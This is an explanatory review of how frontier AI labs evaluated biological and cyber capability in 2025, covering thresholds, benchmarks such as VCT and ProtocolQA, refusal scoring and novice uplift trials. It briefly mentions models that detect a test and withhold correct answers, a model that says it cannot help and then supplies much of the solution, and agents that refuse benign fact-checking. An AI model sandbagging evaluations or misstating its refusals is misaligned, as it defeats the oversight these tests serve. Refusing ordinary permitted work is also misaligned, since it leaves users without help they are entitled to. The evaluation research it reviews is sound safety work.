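# The evaluation evidence behind frontier AI labs' 2025 claims about biological and cyber capability

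## What the labs claimed in 2025 and what the claims mean

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop some of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a new one, each company tests whether it could help people do harm on a very large scale, above all by making biological weapons or attacking computer systems. The company publishes the results with the model, in a document that Anthropic and OpenAI call a system card and Google DeepMind calls a model card or framework report. Each company also has a voluntary safety policy with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it has promised stronger safeguards. The company itself judges whether a model has reached a threshold.

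In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI activated their stronger safeguards for biology without proof that any model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI said its models had not reached the cyber threshold but soon would.

The biology statements began in May with Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than any earlier Claude model had needed, and called this a "precautionary, provisional action". In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, a TIME article, Perrigo quoted the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", by which he meant that Anthropic could not rule the risk out. In June, OpenAI forecast in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that coming models would reach its own "High"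 threshold. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code on a user's behalf, and decided to treat it as High while admitting that it had no "definitive evidence" of the ability. OpenAI reused that sentence for its next flagship model in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

Most of the cyber statements came at the end of the year. In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), OpenAI judged the model, which specialises in programming, "very capable" in cybersecurity but short of High, and expected models to reach High "in the near future". Three weeks later it published a general warning, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), which cited a steep rise in test scores since August. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* noted that the company gave no date for the first High model. Within days, OpenAI's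 *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) gave GPT-5.2-Codex the same rating and repeated the forecast.

Google DeepMind's findings are harder to compare with these because the company sets two thresholds for each danger. The upper one is the Critical Capability Level (CCL). The lower one is an alert threshold, which a model should reach before it gets close to the CCL. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any CCL, but the model had reached the cyber alert threshold, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) later noted. Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, also reached the alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction, and Google could not at first say whether it had reached the CCL. By November, the company had concluded that it had not, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*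 (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Model or statement | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Anthropic cannot rule out that the model has reached the biology threshold; it applies ASL-3 safeguards |
| 18 June | Biology forecast (OpenAI) | OpenAI expects coming models to reach High in biology |
| July | Gemini 2.5 Pro (*Gemini 2.5*) | The model reaches no CCL |
| July | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | OpenAI treats the model as High in biology, as a precaution |
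| 1 August | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | Biology: the model trips the alert, and Google cannot rule out the CCL. Cyber: it trips the alert but is below the CCL |
| 7 August | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | OpenAI treats the "thinking" version as High in biology, as a precaution |
| November | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Biology: the model stays below the alert. Cyber: it trips the alert but is below the CCL |
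| 19 November | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | Biology: OpenAI treats the model as High. Cyber: it is not High, but OpenAI expects models to get there "in the near future" |
| 10 December | Cyber warning (OpenAI) | OpenAI plans as though each new model could reach High in cyber |
| 18 December | GPT-5.2-Codex (OpenAI) | OpenAI's verdicts and forecast are the same as for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |

In this table, "biology" is shorthand for broader categories. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each set one threshold covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and OpenAI sets one covering biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI both prioritize biology in testing because they think a pandemic could do the most damage.

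### Where the companies drew their lines

The definitions come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Google rewrote its definitions in September, between the Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro verdicts, so it has two rows in the table below.

| Company | Biology threshold | Cyber threshold | Compared with |
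|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to obtain and use CBRN weapons | None | Tools available in 2023 |
| OpenAI | The model gives novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | The model removes a bottleneck to attacks at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Tools available in 2021 (biology) |
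| Google DeepMind, until September | The model significantly helps an actor with few resources to follow scientific protocols, and so makes a mass-casualty event substantially easier to cause | The model cuts the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more | No generative AI (biology) |
| Google DeepMind, from September | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |

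The biology thresholds behind the labs' 2025 claims all concern people of modest skill or means. Anthropic and OpenAI also have higher thresholds, for models that could help a state programme or let an expert create a new biological threat, but neither company said in 2025 that a model was close to reaching them.

The thresholds are much less clear about how much help a model must give to cross them. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that OpenAI's biology threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to the other two companies, whose definitions depend on words like "significantly" and "severe". OpenAI did put figures on severe harm (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), but it did not specify how much likelier a model must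 make such harm. With thresholds this vague, a company cannot tell from a score alone whether a model has crossed one. OpenAI acknowledges this, describing the decision as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

OpenAI also described its cyber threshold differently in April and December. The April policy refers to automating operations. In December, OpenAI described the same threshold as either developing working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully assisting complex and stealthy intrusions. Assisting is a lower bar than automating, while "well-defended" sounds like a higher bar than the April policy's "reasonably hardened". This may only be loose paraphrase, but an imprecise threshold makes a forecast that models will cross it "in the near future" imprecise too.

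Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold. Its policy listed cyber operations among the abilities that needed further investigation, on the grounds that the right threshold was unclear and that the same abilities might help defenders. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a survey of what companies test and publish, recorded "no formal threshold" next to a long list of cyber tests that Anthropic had run and reported in detail. The ASL-3 decision for Claude Opus 4 is therefore not evidence about its cyber capability, because there was no cyber threshold for its test results to cross.

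Google rewrote its framework in September, so its verdicts from before and after then rest on different standards. Deep Think reached a biology alert in August. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that did better on several tests, stayed below that alert in November. Google DeepMind explained that the new framework is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm" and no longer based mainly on capability in isolation. That may well be an improvement, but the change in verdict doesn't show that ability fell.

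The companies have since revised these rules again, so the 2025 claims make sense only under the 2025 definitions. Anthropic (2026) replaced its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026, and Google DeepMind (2025) updated its September announcement to add a new tier, "tracked capability levels", from April 2026.

### The terms in which labs report evidence

Uplift is how much better people do with a model than with other resources alone. In one of Anthropic's trials, people drafting a plan scored 25% on average with only the internet and 63% with both the internet and Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reported this as an uplift of 2.53 times. The difference is 38 percentage points. Ratios and differences can give very different impressions. An increase from 1% to 5% is a fivefold uplift but a gain of only four points. The comparison group's score also limits how large the ratio can be. If people without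 the model score 25%, even a perfect score with the model would be only a fourfold uplift.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. If a company compares each new model only with last year's, every increase in capability might look small, and the company could fail to notice a large total increase. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, guards against this. But a model can then cross the threshold while adding little to what competitors' models already offer.

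Anthropic uses rule-out tests, which aim to show that a model is below a threshold, and rule-in tests, which aim to show that it has reached one. Most of its tests are rule-out tests. Multiple-choice questions on laboratory work are a typical example. Google DeepMind reasons that the knowledge they cover is necessary for causing harm but not sufficient, so a model that fails them is probably safe, while passing them is only weak evidence that it is dangerous. To rule a model in, a company usually has to run a trial to see whether people get further with the model's help, which is slower and much more expensive.

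A company may therefore be unable to say whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic could rule out ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model released alongside Opus 4, but could neither rule it out nor confirm it for Opus 4. In such cases, Anthropic's policy requires it to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind describes the same state as "cannot rule out being at the CCL". The precautionary biology claims in the table (Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and, for a while, Deep Think) mean that the companies could not show these models were below the threshold, not that they had found them to be dangerous.

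A human baseline is the score of people, usually experts, on the same test. Without one, readers can't tell whether a model's score of 40% is weak or strong. Outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro, for example, found it faster than the people in their human baselines at some well-defined cyber tasks, though it had trouble with the hard ones.

A test is saturated when models score too high for it to rule out danger or distinguish one model from another. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of Google's 12 hard cyber challenges, and Google, which had anticipated this, had already commissioned a harder set. A high score on a saturated rule-out test doesn't establish that a model is dangerous, so the company needs another test.

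Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability. Anthropic, for instance, gave its models search tools and specialist software, studied where they failed and rewrote the prompts to address those failures. A low score after weak elicitation shows very little, because a determined attacker might try harder than the testers did. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

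A model trained to refuse questions about weapons will score badly on a test made of such questions, however much it knows. Testers get around this by using a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. For example, participants in Anthropic's planning trial used Claude with its safeguards removed. The results show what the model can do, but they don't show how easily a member of the public could get the released version to do it.

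The last term, pass@k, is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Google DeepMind gave Gemini models between 10 and 200 attempts at each cyber challenge and counted a single success as a solution. The choice of k can matter a great deal. If a model has a chance p of success on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 2%, this is about 18% for 10 attempts, 64% for 50 and 98% for 200. The high figure is relevant to an attacker who can retry easily and can tell at once when an attempt has worked. It would overstate the chances of an attacker whose first failure sets off an alarm, or of a novice in a laboratory who loses weeks and materials with every mistake.

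### A capability that is near and a harm that is near

When a company warns of imminent danger, it may mean that a model will soon be able to do something dangerous, or that someone will soon use a model to do it. These two claims need different evidence.

OpenAI's forecasts were about capability. In June it expected its coming models to reach High in biology, but conceded in the same post that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people would make such weapons and "can't definitively predict real-world misuse". Someone with ill intent would still have to get past the released model's safeguards, find a laboratory and materials, and do work that often fails even for skilled people. Google DeepMind made a similar point about Deep Think in the same document where it could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL. In cyber, the remaining obstacle is often the defender.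 On the day of OpenAI's December warning, Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the brute-force attacks made possible by longer-running models would be caught "pretty easily" in any defended environment. His remark is consistent with the warning, which was about what models can do rather than whether an attack would succeed.

Press coverage tends to conflate capability with risk. OpenAI wrote of High *capability*, but Axios wrote "high" *risk* in its headline. The same article reported that ChatGPT agent "did indeed rate 'high'", when OpenAI had said only that it would treat the agent as High. Google's newer thresholds also blur the distinction because their definitions include expected harm, so a finding that Gemini 3 Pro is below the CCL is partly a judgement about the world outside the model.

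Models can also cause harm without reaching a threshold. OpenAI reserves its thresholds for disasters on the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A criminal who uses a weaker model to extort money from a dozen companies does real damage, but far less than that. A model could also reach High without anyone managing to do anything terrible with it for years. Tests before release measure capability, but assessing harm also requires knowing who is trying to cause it, what they have managed so far, and how well their targets defend themselves.

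## Tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting

The easiest way to measure what a model knows about biology is to give it questions and count the right answers. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. By the end of 2025, models had scored twice as high as virologists on one test of laboratory troubleshooting and lower than biologists on another. Much of the difference comes from how the testers wrote the questions and which human score they chose for comparison.

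### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best known of these tests is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, and the Center for AI Safety created it. According to *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in AI Frontiers, 57 virologists helped develop its 322 questions, many of which include an image. The virologists often started from problems in their own experiments and looked for ones that a web search would not easily solve. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material. The questions cover methods that legitimate virologists use every day but that someone could also misuse.

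The human baseline came from experts who had not written or reviewed the questions they answered. Each expert received questions in their own specialty and could use the internet. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a short announcement of the test, the experts averaged 22.1% and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Because the experts answered different questions, SecureBio also compared o3 with each expert on only that expert's questions, and o3 outscored 94% of them. Hendrycks and Hiscott reported that, among older models, GPT-4o outscored 53% of the experts, Gemini 1.5 Pro 67%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 75% and o1 about 89%.

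The scoring rule explains much of why specialists averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own field. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. Suppose a question has five statements. Someone who judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently, gets the whole question right 0.74^5 of the time, or about 22%. Someone who judges each correctly 85% of the time scores about 44%. These figures are only illustrative, because real questions need not have five statements and errors are rarely independent. But they show how a moderate advantage on each statement can double the final score, so o3 was probably not "twice as good" as a virologist in any ordinary sense.

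GPT-4o, which had already matched the typical expert, was almost a year old when VCT came out. According to the announcement, public models had overtaken experts "many months before our evaluation could confirm it", so VCT gave no advance warning of this ability.

### How the format changes the comparison

OpenAI tested its models on 350 virology questions from SecureBio. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gave the average human score on them as 40%. In November, OpenAI gave the expert baseline as 22.1%, because it had switched, on SecureBio's advice, to the harder version in which the answerer must select every correct statement. All the models beat the human score in both months, but the July and November scores are not comparable.

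Sources also disagree on other details of this baseline. OpenAI calls 22.1% a median, whereas Anthropic and SecureBio call it an average. OpenAI reports 350 questions, the published test has 322, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on a newer model, puts the full set at 279. That developer used only the 107 questions without images, on which experts scored 21.1%. These discrepancies don't change whether models outscore the experts, but they are a reason not to make much of a two- or three-point difference between companies.

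On ProtocolQA, a set of questions by the research organisation FutureHouse, the format did change how models compared with experts. Each question presents a published laboratory protocol with an error added, describes the failed result and asks for the fix. AI Frontiers reported that o3 scored 78% on the multiple-choice version, while human experts averaged 79%. OpenAI changed 108 of the questions to require short written answers and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%, and their "consensus" score, presumably for the group's combined answers, was 54%. Every model that OpenAI plotted in July, November and December scored below both figures.

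Experts scored much lower without the answer options, and the models' scores dropped even more. Options help anyone who can recognise a good answer but could not have produced it. Someone troubleshooting a failed experiment has no answer options, so the version that requires written answers is probably closer to real use.

From April to July, one model appeared to have beaten the median scientist by one point. OpenAI had reported 43% for a helpful-only o3 that could browse the web, but replaced this with a lower figure after further "decontamination", which means removing cases where a model had found the answer online instead of working it out. OpenAI has since blocked certain websites during the test, run a classifier over the browsing records and checked the suspicious ones by hand. A one-point lead would have meant little anyway, because a score near 40% has a margin of error of about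 nine points either way if the 108 questions are a random sample of those OpenAI could have asked. OpenAI's published error bars omit most of this uncertainty, as the company acknowledges, because they mainly reflect how much a model's answers vary when it repeats the same questions.

It is not very reassuring that models stayed below the median PhD scientist, because OpenAI's High threshold concerns help for novices, and a novice could learn a lot from an assistant slightly worse than a working biologist. Hendrycks and Hiscott complained that companies were setting their bars so high that virologists, who have the skills to do serious harm, might fall below them. Their complaint is a good reason not to treat a score below the experts' as proof of safety.

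### Tests of tacit knowledge

Two of OpenAI's other tests concern tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing laboratory work. OpenAI built one with Gryphon Scientific, a company with experience of dangerous pathogens in national security work. Its multiple-choice questions have never been published, so the answers are unlikely to have been in models' training data. Some of the questions are obscure to anyone who does not know the people in the field, and others to anyone who has not tried the procedure.

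OpenAI compares models' scores on this test with two human scores: 63%, for a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, and 80%, for the expert consensus. In July, every model beat 63% and none beat 80%. In November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 77%, and in December OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex scored four points lower. A score of 77% is better than about four in five of the experts but worse than their consensus, so giving only one of these comparisons would mislead readers.

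The other test, TroubleshootingBench, was new in the second half of the year. PhD scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had used, and changed several steps in any that came from a publication. For each protocol, they wrote three short-answer questions about a realistic mistake and its result, for a total of 156. Twelve other PhD experts took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th percentile, 36.4%, as an "indicative threshold". With twelve people, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score, so one unusually good or bad participant could move it noticeably. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the highest result in November, 40%, but only after OpenAI counted its refusals as successes.

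These results are hard to reconcile with those from the written version of ProtocolQA. Both tests require written answers, and TroubleshootingBench should be harder for models because it uses private protocols and subtler errors. Yet models came close to one of the best experts on TroubleshootingBench and did not reach the median expert on ProtocolQA. The published results do not explain the difference. The experts may have been working further from their own specialties on TroubleshootingBench, which covers virology, genetics, microbiology and protein engineering, or the two small groups may have differed in skill.

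### Anthropic's question sets and long-form tasks

Anthropic ran a different set of tests on Claude Opus 4 and, unlike OpenAI, published a pass mark for most of them.

Biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Deloitte wrote a test of 33 questions about biological weapons. In the summer of 2024, novices with science degrees, people with degrees in relevant fields and experts with relevant PhDs answered them. Anthropic's threshold was matching or beating the experts on 27 questions. Claude Opus 4 beat them on 17, one fewer than two older Claude models. Anthropic considered the scores unreliable because human experts graded the answers. Grading error probably doesn't explain the ten-question shortfall, but the one-question drop from the older models is not meaningful.

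Anthropic also used four parts of LAB-Bench, the larger FutureHouse collection to which ProtocolQA belongs. The pass mark was human-level performance on all four. Opus 4 reached or exceeded that level on protocols, DNA sequences and cloning, but fell well short on interpreting figures, which alone kept it below the pass mark. It is not obvious that a model's difficulty with reading charts would hold back someone trying to cause harm. Anthropic also gave the models no search or bioinformatics tools in this test, so the scores may understate what Opus 4 could do.

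The long-form virology tasks came closest to ruling in ASL-3 capability. The contractors SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop two tasks in which the model uses software tools to work through a long process step by step. A score below 0.50 would rule out ASL-3 capability on this test, a score above 0.80 would rule it in, and a score in between would call for further evaluation. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task and 0.72 on the other, against 0.55 and about 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4. Most of Opus 4's improvement came from design work on a computer, not from its laboratory instructions.

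Both of Opus 4's scores reflect the best of five attempts. Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic gave a good argument against this kind of scoring. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on a set of "creative biology" questions, but scored 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic considered the average more faithful because an attacker would not know which answer was right. The same argument applies to the long-form tasks wherever an attacker cannot check the work. Taking the best of five is cautious when the aim is to rule out danger, but it can overstate the evidence that a model has reached the threshold.

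| Test | Form | Human score or pass mark | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 questions; select all correct statements | 22.1% (average expert) | o3: 43.8% |
| ProtocolQA | Multiple choice | 79% (average expert) | o3: 78% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 written answers | 42% (median of 19 experts); 54% (consensus) | All OpenAI models below 42% |
| Tacit knowledge set | Multiple choice, unpublished | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (consensus) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: 77% |
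| TroubleshootingBench | 156 written answers on 52 protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile of 12 experts) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: 40%, with refusals as successes |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Multiple choice | Human level on all four | Claude Opus 4: three of four |
| Weapons knowledge questions | 33 questions, graded by hand | Expert level on 27 | Claude Opus 4: 17 |
| Long-form virology tasks | Two multi-step tasks | 0.80 (rule-in) | Claude Opus 4: 0.83 and 0.72 |

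### What to do with a refusal

Safety training makes models refuse some of these questions, so a model's score depends on how testers count refusals. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 20. It scores 50% if refusals count as wrong, 70% if they count as correct, and 62.5% if the refused questions are left out.

In November, OpenAI reported results with and without refusals counted as successes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 77% on the tacit knowledge set is below the expert consensus, but the model passes if refusals count as successes. Refusals are counted this way because the model may know the answer and a determined user may be able to get it. The higher figure is a sensible upper limit, since a model that stays below a threshold even on that count would not reach it by answering the questions it refused. But passing only on that count does not show that the model knows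 those answers.

The method cannot measure a model's knowledge when the model refuses every question. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did this on another OpenAI test, a set of long-form questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. Its score is 0% or 100%, depending on how refusals are counted. OpenAI left this test out of the December system card for GPT-5.2-Codex.

SecureBio prefers to leave refused questions out of the score. This can skew the score, because models do not refuse at random and the questions they answer may be easier or harder than the rest. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Claude Opus 4 still had a higher score on a test about dangerous human pathogens. But Opus 4 had refused more than 90% of that test, so its score was based only on the few questions it answered. SecureBio also found that refusals can be hard to recognise. In a series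 of protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 sometimes said it could not help and then supplied much of the solution.

Testing a helpful-only model avoids most of this, but its score is not a guaranteed upper limit. On one of the long-form virology tasks, Anthropic found that the final versions of its models did better than the helpful-only versions.

### What saturation did to the rule-out claims

Anthropic's pass mark on VCT was the experts' score of 22.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model released without ASL-3 safeguards, had already exceeded it, so Anthropic called the test saturated. The test was therefore no longer an easy way to show that Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 was under the ASL-3 threshold. Sonnet 4 also outscored the experts, but Anthropic still ruled out ASL-3 for it, relying on other evidence that included a trial with human participants and the judgement of expert red-teamers. Beating virologists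 on VCT was thus not enough to put a model over the threshold in 2025.

Not everyone agrees that VCT is saturated. In June 2025, Ho and Berg identified it as the only one of the three most common public tests that wasn't. A year later, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a comparison of how companies define dangerous capability, still reported "considerable room remaining before saturation" at scores of around 52%. The disagreement is mostly about what the test is for. VCT stopped being useful for ruling out danger when models outscored the experts, but it can still separate stronger models from weaker ones until they get nearly everything right.

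Scores have kept rising in 2026:

- GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on VCT before its release in April, and did better than every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio had seen this only once before, with Gemini 3.1 Pro.
- GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in June, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.
- Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, according to *Section 2*, a public summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview.

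Scores have risen 10 to 14 points from o3's 43.8% in a little over a year. Comparison with human experts can no longer measure this gain, because once a model outscores every expert, its rank among them cannot rise. Anthropic's long-form tasks are also nearing their limit. In the Mythos Preview results, scores ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 across models, so the rule-in threshold that Opus 4 passed on one task in 2025 is now roughly the bottom of the range.

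SecureBio has built harder tests in response, including World-Class Biology, which has 96 written-answer questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists possess. In July 2025, SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent on ten of these questions, chosen because they depend on searching the literature and because o3 usually failed them. The agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on the full test in 2026, about nine percentage points more than GPT-5.5.

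Scores on many of these tests are near the maximum, so an average may hide where models are improving. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), looked at individual tasks using item response theory. This statistical method from educational testing uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. The study found that every model now answers many of the tasks correctly, so those tasks give almost no information about which model is better. It also found that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which biosecurity researchers think are the most relevant to real risk.

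### From a test score to a real risk

Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded from VCT that public models raise the risk of an attack "by orders of magnitude", because a few hundred people have trained in the top virology programmes while hundreds of millions use chatbots. The scores don't justify that conclusion, which assumes that anyone with an account can make use of a model's ability to answer a virologist's question. A novice would have to know that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, tell a good answer from a bad one and then carry it out by hand. VCT tests none of these steps, because virologists wrote the questions and described the problem in full.

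Ho and Berg made the most detailed criticism of the tests in use in 2025. They considered VCT much more informative than the alternatives. ProtocolQA uses artificial errors in published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. They thought another common test set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, was close to a science quiz. Like Google DeepMind, they trusted low scores more than high ones, which they called "highly ambiguous".

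Ho and Berg also complained that companies publish so little about their private tests that outsiders must largely take the results on trust. Some of the secrecy keeps dangerous information out of circulation, but Ho and Berg pointed out that companies leave out harmless details as well, such as how much effort they put into elicitation. Companies also have a reason to test gently, because a worrying result brings extra safeguards and delay. Since each company runs its own private tests, nobody knows how one company's model would do on another's tests.

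Ho and Berg also considered two objections that sceptics of the whole danger might raise. The first is that making a weapon takes manual skill learned through practice, which written questions cannot measure. The second is that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg gave both objections some weight but thought them easy to overstate, because virologists do not single out manual skill as the main barrier, some tacit knowledge can be put into words, and many people already have access to laboratories. They agreed with Anthropic and concluded that the ASL-3 precautions were largely justified, because the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make weapons but did not rule it out.

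SecureBio answers this kind of criticism in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, arguing that tests sit between pure theory and trials with people in real laboratories, much as test-tube studies sit between chemistry and clinical trials. A new test costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to build, and far less to rerun on each new model. A trial large enough to give a clear answer costs millions, and its result may be out of date within months. Requiring trial-quality evidence for every release would leave most releases with no evidence.

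That argument strongly supports running the tests, though SecureBio builds many of them and so is not a neutral party. It gives less support for drawing conclusions about risk from the results, which SecureBio does not really try to defend. It writes that "the linkage between eval performance and harm potential is poorly understood", and lists several ways a score can mislead. Answers can leak into training data and inflate the score. Weak elicitation can lower it, as can a model that detects the test and withholds correct answers. A model's usefulness may also jump at a skill level that nobody can identify beforehand, as happened with coding agents. SecureBio still defends using the tests to rule out danger, but warns that wrongly clearing a dangerous model would do far more harm than a false alarm.

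*The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a December 2025 talk by the SecureBio researcher Cai (2025), offered more direct evidence that scores reflect ability outside the test. His team had validated AI-written protocols in a laboratory. This is a real advance on marking written answers. It shows that a model's instructions can be correct, but not whether a beginner could follow them.

By 2026, the gap between test scores and real-world risk was widely accepted. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* noted marked improvement across biology tests and called its meaning for society "unclear". In late August 2026, Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, posted *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, a preprint that reviews hundreds of papers on this question. He described its main subject as what the tests measure and how far that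 is from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner had spent years at Signature Science, the contractor that helped to build Anthropic's long-form tasks. His summary praises the people who make the tests, and he treats connecting scores to risk as work still to do. He also ran into the refusal problem himself when he asked AI agents to check the facts in his manuscript, and nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject.

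SecureBio has proposed making that connection by looking for what it calls "correlates of uplift". Researchers would record exactly where participants in a laboratory trial went wrong despite a model's help. They would find or write test questions about the same steps and check whether newer models answer them correctly. If the test scores correlated with the participants' success, a cheap test could replace an expensive trial each time a company released a model. The method depends on good initial trials in which novices use a model to answer questions, write plans or do the laboratory work themselves.

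## Trials of novices answering questions and writing plans

To measure uplift, testers have to give a model to some people, withhold it from others and compare the results. Few companies had done this by the middle of 2025. In July, the Future of Life Institute looked for human uplift trials at Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, and listed only Anthropic's. The institute evidently did not count a trial that OpenAI ran in early 2024 with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students. OpenAI found no statistically significant benefit, but the trial used GPT-4, which was far less capable than the models in the 2025 claims.

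### Anthropic's planning trial

In Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, groups of 8 to 10 novices had up to two days to plan how a hypothetical attacker would acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic hired the novices through SepalAI and Mercor, two companies that supply people for AI projects. The control group had only basic internet resources. The others also had a helpful-only version of Claude, with its extended thinking mode and research tool, but nobody advised them on how to use it. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

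Anthropic reported that people in this trial averaged 25% ± 13% with only the internet and 63% ± 13% with Opus 4, an uplift of 2.53 times. People with Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, an uplift of 1.70 times. In the previous round of testing, the uplift with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.53 times.

Every participant, with or without a model, also made critical failures, meaning mistakes serious enough to defeat the whole plan. Because the rubric gives credit for each step, a plan can score 63% and still be certain to fail, so the score should not be read as a probability of success.

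### Why the danger level was out of reach

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, and that an uplift of five times or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk.

Because the control group scored 25%, people using Opus 4 would have needed an average of 70% to reach 2.8 times that score. The danger limit of five times would have required 125%, which is impossible. The other danger limit was also out of reach if "raw uplift" means the difference between the two scores, because 25% plus 80 points is 105%. Both limits can be reached only if the control group scores 20% or less, and at exactly 20% everyone with the model would have to write a perfect plan.

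Because the control group scored 25%, no result in the trial could have shown that Opus 4 was dangerous by Anthropic's own standard. The trial could only rule out that danger or leave the question open.

The trial was also too small to rule out an uplift above the 2.8 limit. Anthropic does not define its ± figures. Even if they are standard deviations, the most favourable possibility, a rough 95% range for Opus 4's uplift would run from 1.7 to 3.6 times, because each group had only nine people. If the figures measure the uncertainty of the averages instead, the range is wider. A single person could have changed the result. If one of the nine people in the control group had scored about 23 points lower, the group would have averaged 22.5% and the uplift would have been 2.8.

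Opus 4's result of 2.53 was formally within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3 capability. Given the size of the groups, that was the right reading. But the result doesn't prove that the model was nearly dangerous, since the data are also compatible with a much smaller effect.

Sonnet 4's result was clearer. The same rough calculation gives a range of 1.1 to 2.5 times, which is below the limit, and the control group's average would have had to be as low as 15% for Sonnet 4 to reach 2.8. However, Anthropic tested an earlier version that was probably less capable than the one it released, so the trial is weaker evidence about the released model.

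### Novices with several models

In February 2026, SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a larger study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 57 novices computer-based tasks from eight sets, including VCT, LAB-Bench and World-Class Biology.

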